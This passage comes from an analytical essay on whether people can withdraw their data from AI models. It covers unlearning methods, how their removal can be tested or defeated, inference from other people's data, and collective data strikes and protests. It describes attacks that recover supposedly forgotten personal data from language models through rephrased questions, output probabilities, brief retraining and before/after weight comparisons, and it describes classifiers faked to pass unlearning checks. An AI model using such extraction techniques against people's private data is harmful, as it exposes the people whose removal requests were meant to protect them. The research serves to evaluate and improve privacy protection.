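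The method improved four combinations of small models and tasks. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the corrected model's answers to the problem prompts 73% to 81% of the time. But the aim was to improve the model, not to make one that had never learned from a particular rater. Liu and colleagues decided against deleting the comparisons and retraining, partly because of the cost. Their other reason was that retraining would remove the comparisons' influence even on prompts where they helped, but a rater who leaves is asking for that influence to be removed from the whole model.

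They also argue that nobody can unlearn comparisons directly from the language model, because it writes single answers rather than comparing pairs. This obstacle looks smaller for direct preference optimisation, which calculates a loss for each pair from the language model's own probabilities. A developer could reverse that loss without a reward model, though doing so would carry the same risk of reversing the rater's vote.

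Before removing a rater's data, a company might want to know how much it affected the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate this for single comparisons without retraining. Their method calculates how the reward model's weights would shift if one comparison counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the model's errors on a chosen set of test comparisons. To make this practical, they compress the record of each comparison's effect on the weights from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

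The method flagged 100 comparisons in a public dataset from Anthropic as suspicious, and human reviewers judged 47 of them to be mislabelled. A company could add up the estimates for all of one rater's comparisons to get a rough idea of her influence on the reward model, though not on the chatbot.

One person's data may often have had almost no influence on the model. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) make a model unlearn bad examples to improve its behaviour. They found that a single example had a nearly negligible effect on the weights, so they measured groups of 32. Unlearning some groups improved the model, but unlearning others made it worse, even though the model was supposed to avoid every example.

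Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty when a system keeps learning from its users, because what one user teaches it changes what the next user sees, and so changes that user's feedback. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "largely unaddressed" and solve it for systems with a limited number of situations and actions. Their algorithm keeps running totals of the feedback and adds noise to them, so that one user rarely changes what it does next. When a user leaves, the algorithm replaces them with a neutral dummy user. The result must be statistically indistinguishable from what would have happened if the dummy had been there from the start.

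Removing a user's data takes, on average, a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed for full retraining, where T is the number of user sessions and ρ limits how much one user can affect the outcome. With a million sessions and ρ = 0.01, that is about 4%. A smaller ρ reduces the computation but requires more noise, so the system learns more slowly. The result shows that exact removal is possible in principle, but chatbot companies could not use the method today because a chatbot can face far more situations than these systems can handle.

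For now, the practical option is to wait for the next round of post-training and leave out comparisons from everyone who has withdrawn since the last one. The company can do this only if it still knows who made each comparison. Anthropic detaches feedback from user IDs, which protects privacy but may make it impossible to find a user's ratings if she later asks to withdraw them.

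## Testing whether the removal worked

If the company tells the hospice nurse that her essays and chats are gone from its chatbot, she will probably check by asking the chatbot about herself. If its answers contain nothing about her, her data may be gone, or the chatbot may only have learned not to mention her. Stronger tests can help distinguish these two cases, but most need more access than she has.

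| Test | What it measures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Whether the model reveals the information when asked plainly | The chatbot |
| Rephrased questions | Whether another wording brings it out | The chatbot |
| Output probabilities | Whether traces remain in the model's ranking of possible answers | The probability of each possible next word |
| Further training | Whether the information returns more easily than a new fact could be learned | The ability to train the model |
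| Membership test | Whether a text looks familiar to the model | Probabilities, and ideally a similar model trained without the text |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Whether the model behaves as if it had never had the data | A second model trained without the data |

### Asking the model

Many benchmarks count a failure to give the expected answer as forgetting. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that a model could then score well by refusing every question. A complete failure to answer is also not always the right target, since a model retrained without the nurse's essays might still guess some things about her correctly. Yoon, Jun and No would reserve "unlearning" for results that are nearly indistinguishable from retraining.

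Few benchmarks fully test whether a model matches one retrained without the removed data. TOFU, the set of invented authors on which Zhang and colleagues tested NPO, includes this comparison, but several later studies left it out. MUSE makes the comparison for privacy leakage but not for memorised text or facts. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has no retrained model, and WMDP measures whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, regardless of which data it came from. Yoon and colleagues therefore class both RWKU and WMDP as tests of suppression.

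Rephrasing a question can recover much of the information a model seems to have forgotten. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught Llama-3.2-3B about TOFU's authors and then applied four unlearning methods, including NPO. Several of the unlearned models scored above 0.91 out of 1 for resembling a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. A second language model then reworded the questions, for example as role play or multiple choice, and tried again when an attempt failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers leaked forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time.

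These percentages are rough. The test used 40 questions about two authors, and an automated judge counted any answer scoring above 0.2 as a leak, a threshold low enough to include some lucky guesses. When people checked ten answers, they agreed with the judge on seven. Still, the nurse shouldn't conclude much from a chatbot that fails to answer one plain question.

### Looking behind the answers

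A model can also give a useless answer while its output probabilities still contain the right one. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details.

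After one form of gradient ascent, the DeepSeek model gave nonsense answers to questions about the postcodes targeted for removal, so it received a perfect forgetting score. The researchers could still recover nearly 97% of the postcode information from its output probabilities. The postcode test covered only five people, but the same method recovered nothing from a comparison model that had never seen their details, so the information must have come from training.

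Teaching the model to refuse was no safer. Its forgetting score on birth years fell from 82% to 3% under a similar test. NPO did better, although a wider search still found traces of the postcodes.

Further training can test whether a model has lost information or only stopped revealing it. If a little training brings back far more than a model without the data could learn or guess, the information was probably still there. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods this way, using Llama-3.2-3B and personal details from the published emails of the energy company Enron. The table gives the share of details that each model revealed when the developer had a fifth of them to use for unlearning.

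| Model | Direct questions | After brief further training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The retrained model reached 13.1% without having seen the emails, probably because addresses often follow a pattern, so the fair target is 13.1% rather than zero. Gradient ascent and NPO missed it by a wide margin because they mostly changed the model's last layers. RMU, which alters the model's internal representations of the forgotten material, came close, but the model's score on questions about ordinary news fell from 27.4 to 8.4. Some methods that train the model on replacement answers increased leakage, in one case to 40.7% on direct questions.

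### Testing whether a text was in the training set

The nurse may care more about whether the company still uses her essays than about what the chatbot reveals. Membership tests estimate whether a model was trained on a text, usually by checking whether the model assigns it an unexpectedly high probability. Researchers measure the accuracy of these tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

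*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. It compared texts the models had been trained on with unseen texts, matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests scored only 0.68 on average. When the two groups of texts were no longer matched, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a test can appear to detect training when it is detecting a difference in topic or date.

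A nearly identical model trained without the text is a much better comparison. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B with some of the data replaced. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one of each pair to insert, and compared the resulting model with the official one. For documents inserted once, this test had an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it identified 3.8% of the inserted ones.

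Suppose that 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, and that the test flags about 4% of those 200 and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 8 documents that were in the training data and 998 that weren't, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Reaching the same 80% took 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained separately on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier published version of OLMo. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the test caught most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

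The nurse's 500 essays might therefore be enough in principle, especially if other sites have copied them. She would also need similar essays she had never published, access to the chatbot's probabilities, and a closely matched model trained without her work. She might have the unpublished essays, but hardly anyone outside the company could get the matched model.

A negative result is also weak evidence of removal unless the test could detect the data beforehand. Chen and colleagues tried a common membership test on their Enron model and got an AUC of 0.44 before unlearning and 0.42 afterwards, both worse than guessing, so the test couldn't show that anything had been removed.

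### When someone has both versions

A model retrained without the nurse's data passes the comparison with a retrained model by definition. But it can still help expose her if someone also has the old version, because the differences between the two models reflect how her data affected the old one.

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated patient records. It assumed an attacker who already knew some of a patient's details, such as name and date of birth. The retrained model alone revealed none of the removed records word for word, the old model revealed 14%, and using both revealed 21%. On news articles, using both models raised exact recovery from 10% to 22% for Phi-1.5, a small model, and from 38% to 44% for Llama 2 7B.

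Most of the exposure in the patient test came from the old model, which would have leaked data even if nobody had asked for removal. The researchers repeated only the fine-tuning stage, usually after removing a tenth of its data. Two commercial chatbots trained separately from the start would differ in many other ways, which might hide the effect of one person's data. But adding unrelated data to the new model reduced recovery only slightly, and adding enough noise to prevent recovery made the model much less useful.

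Approximate unlearning can reveal even more about what was removed. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructed removed text by using the model's weights from before and after unlearning, without knowing any of the text beforehand. With Llama 2 7B and the TOFU benchmark, it recovered at least 90% of the removed samples word for word after each of six unlearning methods. Companies often keep old versions to investigate problems or undo an update, and anyone may have saved an old version of a model with public weights.

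A request to be forgotten can therefore draw attention to the person who made it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier research that identified removed records by comparing a model's behaviour before and after the removal. The nurse's diagnosis may have been one detail among billions before her request, but removing it places it in the much smaller set of details that changed.

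This is a reason for companies to restrict access to old versions and to combine many removals in a routine release. It is a weak reason for the nurse not to request removal, at least with a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret. Someone whose data are in a downloadable model has more to worry about, since a request can't recall copies already downloaded.

### What unlearning is still good for

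Unlearning can still be useful despite these results. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance, but think it can offer limited benefits. They suggest that policymakers consider what counts as "reasonable best efforts" when a company relies on it. A patient's relative who asks a chatbot about the nurse can't inspect its probabilities or retrain it, so cutting leakage on direct questions from 14.5% to 0.5% would be an improvement for the nurse.

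That defence also fits the European regulators' test, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use. It is weaker for models with public weights and for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a fine-tuning service to restore private information.

Some recent methods make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to unlearning that mostly changes the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Its method targets the minor patterns instead, and much less of the forgotten knowledge returned. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted further training better than gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as retraining. Chen and colleagues reduced the recovery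 rate to about 30% by intervening in several layers, and damaged the model much less than RMU did.

However, progress on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee progress on the harder test. *BLADE* (2026) reduced a leakage score on TOFU to 0.01, compared with 1.23 for NPO, but its result deteriorated when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material.

### Who can check, and what a company could certify

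The decisive test is to compare the model with one trained without the person's data, but outsiders rarely have the training set, exact training procedure or computing power to make that second model. The company has all three, but it usually chose approximate unlearning to avoid the expense of retraining.

Developers can also cheat a test that checks only a model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes image classifiers built to give the answers a checker would expect after unlearning, with their internal representations unchanged. These fakes passed existing checks about 97% of the time. A better check compared the internal workings of the old and new models on the removed data and on similar data the developer had kept. It judged 98.9% of cases correctly when the removal request covered a whole class of images, and 94.9% when it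 covered individual samples. It also rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

These rates may not carry over to language models. The check also requires access to both versions of the model, which is what Wu and colleagues needed to recover removed data. An auditor should therefore work inside the company's systems, without taking a copy of either version. The auditor would also need proof that the company runs the model it submitted, which the method of Zhou and colleagues does not cover.

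In *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, verification involves the person who requests removal, the company that carries it out, and an auditor who checks it. Under *TrustErase* (2026), a trusted authority does the initial training, then certifies that the provider has applied the requested unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the company prove it carried out the unlearning procedure without revealing the data or the model.

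Both schemes have to be in place before anyone asks for their data to be removed. In *zkUnlearner*, the data's owner also registers a dataset in advance and later specifies which entries to remove. That could work for a hospital that supplies patient records, but not for a blogger who never dealt with the company.

A company could already give the nurse a more useful answer than "your data are gone". It could tell her which copies it found, which models it trained on them, and whether it retrained, adjusted or only filtered the current model. It could publish the results of testing that model with rephrased questions and after further training, with a smaller retrained model for comparison. Most usefully, it could name the first model it trained from scratch without her data and let an auditor confirm this from the training records.

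### Why no test covers values

Passing every test would not show that the nurse's influence on the chatbot's values was gone, because these tests check for facts, texts or particular skills. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to maths problems. It may stop reproducing the solutions but keep the general skill it learned from them. A chatbot could also forget every sentence the nurse wrote and still be more honest with dying patients because of her.

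It would also be hard to separate her influence from other people's. In the OLMo experiment, the model still assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the researchers had left out, because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a particular paper.

A direct test would train many models with her data and many without, then ask them all the same moral questions. In the earlier example, one rater's departure moved the predicted preference from 70% to 69.7%. Suppose it moved the chatbot's answers by the same 0.3 percentage points, and that chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company would need this many models in each group:

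2 × (2.49 × 1 / 0.3)² ≈ 138

No company will train 276 large models to answer one person's request. One person in a training set of millions would presumably have a far smaller effect than one rater in 100, so a real test would need even more models.

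## Limiting what can be predicted from other people's data

The company's chatbot may still guess the hospice nurse's diagnosis or her views on honesty from what other patients and nurses have written, even if the company removes everything she ever wrote and every test shows that the removal worked. A deletion request can't stop these guesses because they are based on other people's data.

### The tyranny of the minority

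Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this problem the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people disclose something about themselves, a company can learn which easily observed traits go with it, then look for those traits in everyone else. So the disclosures of a consenting minority determine what the company can infer about the majority who don't consent.

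Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had told it by joining its baby shower registry. Target's analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's purchases and searched other customers' records for similar ones. Target could then list a woman as probably pregnant even if she had never heard of the registry.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of the same problem. The model measures a company's uncertainty about a person's attitude by the variance, the average squared error of the company's best guess. If the nurse's attitude and a colleague's have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, a company that learns the colleague's exact attitude can account for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the nurse's. The typical error is the square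 root of the variance, so it falls by only 40%, and the guess is still far from perfect.

Real data are less exact, so in the model people share their attitude plus some random noise. If the noise varies as much as the attitudes do, the colleague's data account for 32% of the variance in the nurse's attitude. The nurse's own data would account for 50% if only she shared, but they add only about 28 percentage points once her colleague has shared. She then has less left to protect, so a price of 0.50 would fall to 0.28. If their attitudes have a correlation of 0.9, the company can buy both women's data for 0.44 in total, which is less than it would pay for one woman's data alone.

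In this model, people who give up data for a free service may still care a great deal about privacy. They may accept little in return because other people's data has already revealed most of what theirs would. Economists have often taken this willingness as evidence that people care little about privacy. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a column on the same research, adds that the data may also reveal something about people who don't use the service.

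Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's. This might work for advertising profiles, but it is a poor fit for preference data because developers want the reward model to learn what raters have in common. Differential privacy for the nurse's own data doesn't help either, because she has supplied none.

A correlation of 0.8 between two people is unusually high, and a company is more likely to have weak clues from many people. Suppose every pair of nurses has a correlation of 0.3, and the company knows the exact attitudes of n of them. Together, these account for the following share of the variance in another nurse's attitude:

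n × 0.3² / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.3)

One colleague accounts for 9%, ten for 24% and a hundred for 29.32%. If one of the hundred refuses, the figure is 29.31%, so that refusal barely protects the nurse. Barocas and Nissenbaum likewise argue that withholding consent loses value as the people who do consent become more representative of the population. But in this example the share never exceeds 30%, however many nurses disclose their attitudes. To learn more, the company needs data from the nurse herself or from people who resemble her more closely.

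### Predicting a person

Experiments with simulated respondents suggest that real predictions have a similar limit. A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as a particular person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

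| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Demographics, after training on other participants' answers | 62.2% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, after training on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

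The third row is closest to the situation of someone who refuses to share her data. The model has learned from everyone else's answers and is given only her age, sex, politics and similar details. It predicts her answers about three points better than guessing the most common answer every time. Adding her own interview and survey answers improves its predictions by another 13 points. Refusing therefore makes her answers a good deal harder to predict, at least for questions of this kind.

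However, the refusal has to be fairly complete. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so 24 minutes of conversation revealed nearly as much as two hours. A few long evenings with a chatbot could presumably reveal as much.

Other studies have also found that demographics predict little about an individual. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and no model beat it, while logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, was right 62.2% of the time. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 points worse than the table. A company doesn't need a language model to make these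 guesses, so a law that covered only AI would miss many of them.

It is less clear how much a person's own data reveal. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested how well it predicted that person's answers in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.629, these "digital twins" scored 0.748, while models given only demographics scored 0.746. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones.

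These results probably differ from Park and colleagues' because of the questions as well as the models. Personal data seem to help most in predicting matters close to those a person has already discussed. Park and colleagues found that neither interviews nor surveys improved their predictions of choices in games played for real money. A model can also score well on accuracy without having learned anything about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that personality predictions from people's own writing often stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low.

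### Predicting a group

Predicting a group's views is much easier than predicting one person's. If a company knows that 70% of hospice nurses favour telling patients the truth, it can describe the group correctly. But if it guesses that each nurse favours the truth, it will be wrong about 30% of them and will not know which ones. When Chen and colleagues asked models for the percentage of people choosing each answer instead of a single answer, the models came close to the real distribution of American opinion.

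*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, without individual records. On opinion surveys, the model correctly predicted 84% of the time whether a group would choose an answer more or less often than its country as a whole, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Imam founded the company that sells the model, and these results come from the kinds of survey it was trained on. On new questions, two general-purpose Claude models were more accurate than Imam's model.

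Imam counts the method's lack of a consent process as a privacy advantage. That is fair for facts about individuals, because published percentages rarely identify anyone. But without a consent process, members of these groups cannot refuse this use of their answers.

The nurse's diagnosis is a fact about one person, so group figures alone won't reveal it. But to shape a chatbot's values, the company only needs to know what nurses in general think. It could even fill in the preferences of people who have left, using predictions from other people's data. Refusing to share her data therefore protects the nurse's secrets better than it keeps her opinions, or opinions like hers, out of the model.

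### Where the predictions fail

Models often exaggerate how much a person's identity determines their opinions. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in Chen and colleagues' simulations it explained up to 67%. In half of the American cases and most of the international ones, the models misidentified the group that held an attitude most strongly. Larger models were no better at this.

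*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found nearly the opposite error. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity hardly changed the model's answers, and the small changes didn't reliably move the answers toward the new group's real views. The models and prompts differed between studies, which may explain the conflict. Predictions based on race were the weakest and depended most on the wording of the prompt.

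Nationality can also distort predictions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested simulated respondents against the European Social Survey and found that their answers reflected assumptions about a country rather than individuals' attitudes. It also cites earlier work in which models' default answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

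More personal data can reduce some of these inequalities in accuracy. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. The gap by political ideology also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew. People whom models predict badly must therefore choose between giving a company more data and risking that it acts on wrong guesses about them.

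### Whether individual control is the wrong tool

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so that they can apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. Viljoen thinks privacy law has misunderstood this purpose. It concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data, and largely ignores the "horizontal" relations among people who share a feature.

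In one of Viljoen's examples, Adam, a former gang member, posts photos of his tattoos and labels them as gang-related to help identify other members. A company trains a recognition system on the photos, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam gave his data willingly and approves of the result, so a clearer consent form or an easier opt-out for him would not have protected Ben.

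Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which data to collect and for what purposes, weighing the interests of everyone affected. This would give Ben a say, but it could override the nurse's refusal. Viljoen accepts that public services such as healthcare and clean water may require some compulsory data collection, provided its purposes and conditions are democratically legitimate.

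Viljoen is right about patterns that many people share. If one nurse in a hundred withholds her data, she can't protect the other 99 or stop their data from being used to make predictions about her. But the evidence suggests that individual rights can limit detailed predictions about a particular person. In Park and colleagues' study, a right to withhold one's own interview and survey answers would have prevented the 13-point gain in accuracy.

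Viljoen would keep some of these rights. People should still be able to object when someone singles them out in data meant to show general trends, and should have rights over biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. Individual refusal can also protect others. In another version of the tattoo example, the authorities photograph Adam in custody. A right to refuse would probably have kept his tattoo out of the database, which would have helped Ben. Individual control seems to work well for details that only the nurse can supply, but poorly for whatever she has in common with other people.

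### What a rule on inference would have to forbid

Viljoen describes a woman called Amy who is in the first three months of pregnancy. A company could learn this from her fertility app, or it could infer a 95% chance that she is pregnant from what she has in common with women known to be pregnant. Amy has the same interest in keeping her pregnancy private either way, but a rule on collection stops only the first method. Banning the collection of such data altogether would also prevent other women from using a fertility app. A rule on inference could let them share their data with the app while forbidding the company to apply the resulting pattern to Amy.

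Such a rule would have to forbid companies from estimating certain facts about an identifiable person, such as pregnancy or illness, without that person's agreement, whatever data they used. It would also have to forbid acting on the estimate or passing it on. Uncertain estimates would have to be covered too. If the law applied only to estimates with at least 95% confidence, a company might act on a 90% guess, and people like Ben can suffer from wrong guesses as well as right ones. The rule would also need to cover substitutes for the estimate. Otherwise, Target could have avoided the word "pregnant" and sent baby advertisements to everyone with a certain shopping pattern.

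A chatbot following this limit would decline to estimate whether the nurse has cancer when a relative gives her name and symptoms. It could still answer the nurse's own question about the same symptoms, because she has asked for the inference. The European regulators' test for anonymous models doesn't clearly cover the relative's question, because a good guess based on other patients' posts contains none of the nurse's own data.

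Enforcement would be difficult, because a company can make an inference without anyone outside knowing. Regulators could more easily detect its use, for example by checking which customers receive an advertisement or testing what a chatbot says about invented people. Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest learning from the ethical review of medical research. A similar review could rule out some inferences in advance, even if most customers would have agreed to them.

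No reasonable rule could stop a company from learning that most hospice nurses favour honesty, because the same rule would ban opinion polls. Building a chatbot that follows the majority's view doesn't require inferring anything about a particular nurse, and the nurses who gave their opinions may well want them to count. A limit on what companies can infer from other people's data could therefore help keep a nurse's diagnosis private, but it couldn't stop a company from training a chatbot on views she shares with others.

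## Withdrawing as a group

One nurse's refusal barely limits what a company can predict about hospice nurses, and joint refusal also gives little protection against prediction unless nearly everyone joins. In the earlier example, ten colleagues revealed most of what a hundred did about the nurse's attitude. Joint refusal is more promising as a way to bargain, provided the group holds something the company needs.

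### Data strikes

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have because technologies depend on their data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They can also poison a system by supplying harmful data, or give their data to a competitor they prefer. A small strike does little damage to a large system, because each additional piece of data improves the system less than the one before. The same number of people can help a new competitor considerably by giving it their data, because it has little to begin with.

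Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against film recommenders. They took the films each user had rated at least four stars out of five and measured what share the system ranked at the top of that user's list. The share was 77.4% with everyone's data and about 76% for a system that ignored personal taste. A strike by 30% of users lowered it from 77.4% to 76.7%, which removed about half the benefit of personalisation.

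In a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike removed only 37% of the benefit. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer received personalized recommendations. Everyone else lost 4% of the benefit, compared with 25% in the smaller dataset. Chatbot users who opt out of training, by contrast, usually get the same answers as before, so a strike is easier to join but does less harm to the company.

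The closest test on language models is the opt-out experiment by Fan and colleagues, which amounts to a strike by website owners. A model trained without the sites that had refused AI crawlers, which supplied 8% of the training text, did about as well as one trained on everything. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the model averaged 42.6% on ten tests of general knowledge, compared with 42.5% for the one trained on everything. The researchers think other sites filled the gap by republishing articles or reporting the same facts.

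Medical text was an exception. When Fan and colleagues restored the largest medical sites late in training, the longer-trained of their two models improved from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research. The gain and the models were both small, but the result suggests that a strike works best where few other people can supply the same material. Hospice nurses may be hard to replace in this way, at least for difficult cases.

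Besides using copies, developers can license text from whoever controls a platform or have a model generate it. If paid raters went on strike, a company could give many of their comparisons to a much cheaper AI grader. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even publishers may have little bargaining power if the industry can do without licences. Better methods of calculating what data are worth would make negotiations easier, but wouldn't remove that imbalance.

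### Changing data instead of withholding it

A strike can only take away a group's share of the data. A group that keeps contributing can try to teach the model something specific, which Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied for classifiers, systems that sort things into categories. Suppose some freelancers want a platform's classifier to credit them with a certain skill. They all add the same unusual character to their résumés and, where they can, label those résumés with the skill. Their success, S, is the probability that the classifier later assigns the skill to a résumé containing the character. If the group makes up a share α of the population and the classifier is ideal, then

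S(α) ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

ξ is the share of other people's résumés that already contain the character. Δ measures how strongly those résumés favour a different label, and is at most 1. The group's critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen level of success. The table shows the success the formula guarantees in the worst case, Δ = 1.

| Group's share of the population | Signal in 0.1% of other people's data | Signal in 5% of other people's data |
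|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | No guarantee |
| 1% | 90% | No guarantee |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 55% |
| 33% | Over 99% | 90% |

A tiny group can succeed with a rare signal because the group's data competes only with other data containing that signal. Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés, using a small language model as the classifier. The group achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred résumés when it controlled both text and labels, and a few hundred when it could change only the text.

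Nurses could probably use this method to make a classifier react to a rare phrase. Changing how a chatbot talks to dying patients would be much harder, because so many other people write about death and honesty. The chatbot case resembles the right-hand column of the table, where a group needs about a third of the population to be sure of 90% success.

Groups can also get in each other's way. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, tested pairs of groups on language classification and recommendation. In some cases, a group that almost always succeeded alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when another group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, point out that real campaigns tend to be fragmented, and derive guarantees that a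 group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. People can also free-ride, enjoying the benefits of a campaign without joining it, a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces back to twentieth-century social science.

None of these experiments involved a chatbot's moral advice. The best evidence on that is the earlier experiment with survey answers, in which models adopted the views of whichever group supplied more of the training data. It suggests that nurses who want a more honest chatbot would do better to submit many sincere ratings than to strike. They should also avoid poisoning, which is deceptive and possibly illegal. *Data Leverage* warns that it could do harm in systems that support medical decisions.

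### The Stack Overflow protest

In May 2024 the programming forum Stack Overflow announced that it would give OpenAI access to the content its users had written. According to OpenAI's *API partnership with Stack Overflow*, the site had more than 59 million questions and answers. OpenAI would use this content to improve its models and would credit the community in ChatGPT.

Some Stack Overflow users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, as ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reported. They began deleting their answers or replacing them with protests. One of them, an Epic Games designer named Ben, edited those of his answers that other users had found most helpful, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

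Stack Overflow suspended accounts and restored the original posts. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) mentions a seven-day ban for a user who had changed top-rated answers. The moderators held that posts are part of a collective work and that users can delete them only in exceptional cases. Bilic Arar reports in *Do not delete* that the site also warned suspended users not to delete anything after their return.

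The moderators had a point. Deleting an answer to a common programming problem hurts the thousands of strangers who could use it more than it hurts OpenAI. But if Stack Overflow treated the answers as collective when users wanted to remove them, it should also have given the community a say in the OpenAI deal, rather than treating the answers as its own to license.

The protest was also unlikely to succeed because the company held the only copy that mattered to the deal and could reverse any edit. Even successful deletions wouldn't have changed models already trained on the answers or removed the answers from web archives. *Data Leverage* similarly argues that strikes relying on deletion work only if the law makes companies retrain or delete their models. The users' stronger option was to stop writing new answers, which moderators couldn't reverse. But that would have taken longer to hurt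 the company, and other users might have written the answers instead.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori data

Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, was in a much better position because it held the recordings itself. Over about 30 years it had recorded many elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, with particular attention to poorly documented dialects, according to McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*. After it used Māori language data to build speech recognition software, large technology companies tried to buy the rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained that after suppressing the language, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service", as quoted in Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*.

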